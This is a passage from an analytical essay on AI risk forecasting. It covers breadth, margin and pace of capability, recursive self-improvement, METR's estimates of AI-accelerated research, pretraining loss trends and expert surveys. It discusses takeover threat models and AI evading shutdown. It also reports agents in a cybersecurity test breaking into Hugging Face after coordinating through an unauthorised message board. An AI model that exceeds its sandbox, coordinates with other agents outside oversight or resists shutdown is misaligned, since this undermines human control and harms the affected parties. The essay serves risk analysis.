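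If the margin claim is right, a takeover is harder, although small advantages can add up. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that all have to work, and the best people succeed at each step 95 percent of the time while the machine succeeds 97 percent of the time. The people then complete the plan 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰) and the machine 54 percent. But the machine would have opponents, including governments with their own AI systems, and being slightly better than the best individuals does not make it better than all of them working together.

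If the pace claim alone is true, people will get a warning. If AI could beat every hacker in 2030 but couldn't beat the best generals until 2050, governments would have twenty years to respond. Such a delay should lower forecasts of AI risk for 2035 a great deal and forecasts for 2100 much less.

### Misuse of one superhuman skill

The breadth claim should not reassure a bank that fears hackers, because a machine that is good only at hacking can still rob it. Narrow skills might even be easier to misuse. If hacking were like the separable GPU skill that Greenblatt imagined, criminals could move it into a small model, which is cheaper to run and easier to steal.

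The margin claim helps less than it seems to, because a machine can make far more attempts than a person. If an attack on one target works with probability p, and the results on different targets are independent, then

chance that at least one of n attacks works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a one in 1,000 chance of getting into each target has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one if it tries 1,000. A machine with twice the chance per target would raise that to 86 percent. A machine no better than the original attacker would be almost certain to succeed if it tried 10,000 targets. Banks can use the same machines to find and fix their weaknesses first, so this doesn't show that attackers would win overall.

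The claim about pace matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, so a machine can practise hacking almost as fast as it practises chess. Someone developing a biological weapon would have to wait for the results of laboratory experiments.

### Many systems acting together

The breadth claim could be true while a group of specialists, like Kilov's "archipelago of experts", did everything that one general system could do.

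A group of AI systems might be superintelligent even if none of its members is a specialist or superhuman. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) summarises a calculation in *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. If 1,000 copies of a human-level system exist in one year and the number grows tenfold annually, there will be 100 million after five years. The paper's threshold for superintelligence is roughly what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years. A large enough population of fast, human-level copies might pass it.

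This makes the margin claim less reassuring, at least where extra workers help. A hundred million copies could search for software flaws in as many places, but they couldn't predict a coin toss any better than one copy could. If they came from the same system, they would also share its blind spots.

The group would also have to cooperate. Lee expects AI systems to have different owners and different knowledge, so they might keep each other in check. But an incident in July 2026 suggests that keeping systems apart may be difficult. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

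If the pace claim is true, the group of specialist AIs will remain incomplete for a long time, because nobody will have built the ones for the slowest fields. People would still have to do the work in those fields, which would give them some power over the group.

### From AI research to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher could lead to general superhuman capability in four steps:

1. AI systems become better than people at AI research.
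2. Research speeds up.
3. The faster research produces better ways for machines to learn.
4. Developers use these methods to build systems that master other fields.

AI Futures Project expects a loop of this kind to begin within two to ten years of its 2025 essay and calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *AI 2027* scenario depends on the loop. According to the scenario's supporting material, once an AI system is extremely good at AI research, many of its skills will carry over to other fields, so it would not have to become much more capable to master everything else.

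In an online discussion, a critic objected that this step was under-argued given how much of the conclusion depends on it. One of the scenario's authors agreed that the team hadn't justified it thoroughly, because they hadn't got around to doing so, and gave two reasons for believing it. One was that AI research involves long projects in varied situations, so a system that mastered it would learn to plan and act in ways useful elsewhere. The other was that a system with superhuman sample efficiency could quickly learn whatever facts a new field required.

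The argument about planning relies on far transfer, so the human evidence counts against it. The language model that began to check its maths after practising puzzles gives the argument some support, but that model already knew a lot of maths. A system that learned to manage six-month computing experiments might plan well and still not know what a frightened patient is likely to leave out.

The argument about sample efficiency requires only that an AI learn quickly, as Maria does, and doesn't depend on transfer, so the human evidence counts much less against it. But machines still learn inefficiently when they train from scratch, and nobody knows how soon AI research will change that. Better sample efficiency also wouldn't reveal a chip maker's secrets or shorten a five-year medical trial.

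Developers might not need either argument to be right. They already prepare models for one field at a time by collecting data and inventing practice tasks, and AI systems could do that work faster. If preparing a model for a new profession took a week, developers could cover about fifty professions in a year.

How the breadth claim affects this route depends on why the claim is true. If current training methods are the obstacle, a superhuman AI researcher might find better ones. If no possible system could be superhuman at nearly everything, the research would produce many narrow systems, which could still be dangerous as a group. If the margin claim is true, AI researchers would be only slightly better than the best people, but companies could run thousands of them day and night until the companies ran out of computing power for experiments. The systems these researchers built would still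 be only slightly better than people at tasks that leave little room for improvement.

The pace claim is weakest inside an AI company, where most experiments run on computers and hurt nobody if they fail. AI Futures Project adds that AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their argument is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but it is less convincing about hacking, where the system can do much of its damage without anyone's permission.

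### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind's experience shows that writing code faster doesn't necessarily mean doing research faster. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of the lab's code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Yet the lab said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

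On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, because AI may be helping to keep progress steady as research gets harder, or its effect may be too recent to show in the October figures.

The evidence from Anthropic is stronger but harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, but they report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

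METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

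*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed more than AI in late 2025, but it attributes most of the acceleration since then to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

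If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the methods. If a fraction c of earlier progress came from computing power, which has kept growing at its old rate, then doubling overall progress requires

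speed-up in methods = (2 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This is 2.5 when c is one-third and 3 when c is one-half. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a range of two to three for methods, which gives four to nine for researchers' work. She then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

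The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds instead of half, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods would need about four times as much work, not six times. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

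### What pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. At 60 percent, the loss would be 0.51.

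In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model typically gives to the right token was rising by about 2 percent a year and is now rising by about 17 percent. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend put the recent fall at four to ten times the earlier rate.

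This acceleration may have little to do with self-improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by applying two years of human research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits that account. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape could be an artefact of measurement, but he doubts it.

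Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's losses in December, and these also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports that general capability indexes show no matching break in the trend. METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use longer answers.

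For the AI-research route, these measurements are stronger evidence that better AI speeds up research than that faster research leads to broader systems. Anthropic's doubling is for well-defined tasks, and OpenAI measured its losses on code. When Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, one of its four measures showed none. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training may not have targeted. If so, faster progress didn't extend even to programming under unusual conditions.

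### What forecasters expect

Forecasting surveys seldom ask how a catastrophe would happen. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. One of the most important questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. This question is about an AI's ability to act independently, which is different from mastering many fields.

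The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In an early report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

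The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI broadly. A single system had to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

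The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would happen. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

This definition requires breadth but only a modest margin. A system could meet it while losing to the best person in every profession, so the panel's dates are not dates for superintelligence. The survey also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published highlights don't include a separate forecast of whether skill will carry over between fields. The results don't show how much of the experts' disagreement comes from the breadth requirement.

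The panel included 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026. They rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Between the two years, the rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Some forecasts of AI progress already look too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This happened in November 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster in another survey expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human score by 2028. AI had matched that score by July 2026. In the spring survey, all three groups expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of three to four hours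 with 80 percent success. A model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. But computers can check answers in maths and software, so these surprises are better evidence of how fast AI is improving in such fields than of how broad its abilities are.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how much someone who accepts the breadth claim should lower a risk forecast:

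risk = b × r + n

Here b is the chance that general superhuman capability arrives this century, r is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and n is the chance of a catastrophe by routes that don't need it. Adding b × r and n slightly overstates the total risk, because both kinds of catastrophe could happen.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all put the total risk at 10 percent and b at 60 percent, but Ana worries mainly about takeover by one system, Chloe mainly about misuse, and Ben about both. The table shows how their forecasts change as they lower b.

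| | r | n | Total if b is 60% | Total if b is 30% | Total if b is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Ben | 10% | 4% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Chloe | 5% | 7% | 10% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

The same change of mind about breadth removes three-quarters of Ana's risk but only a quarter of Chloe's.

The AI-research route complicates this. Let d be the chance that general superhuman capability arrives directly, as developers extend today's methods, and let a be the chance that AI research produces it if the direct way fails. Then

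b = d + (1 − d) × a

Suppose Ben cuts d to a fifth of its original value because of the research on human expertise. The table shows three versions of Ben, each starting with b at 60 percent and a total risk of 10 percent.

| a | d before | d after | b after | Ben's total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 12% | 12% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 28% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 4% | 52% | 9.2% |

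Ben's forecast falls by almost half if he never believed in the AI-research route, but hardly changes if he expected most of the breadth to come from AI research. He might decide that the human evidence should lower *a* as well, since one argument for that route depends on transfer. Halving *a* to 25 percent in the last row would lower his total to 6.8 percent.
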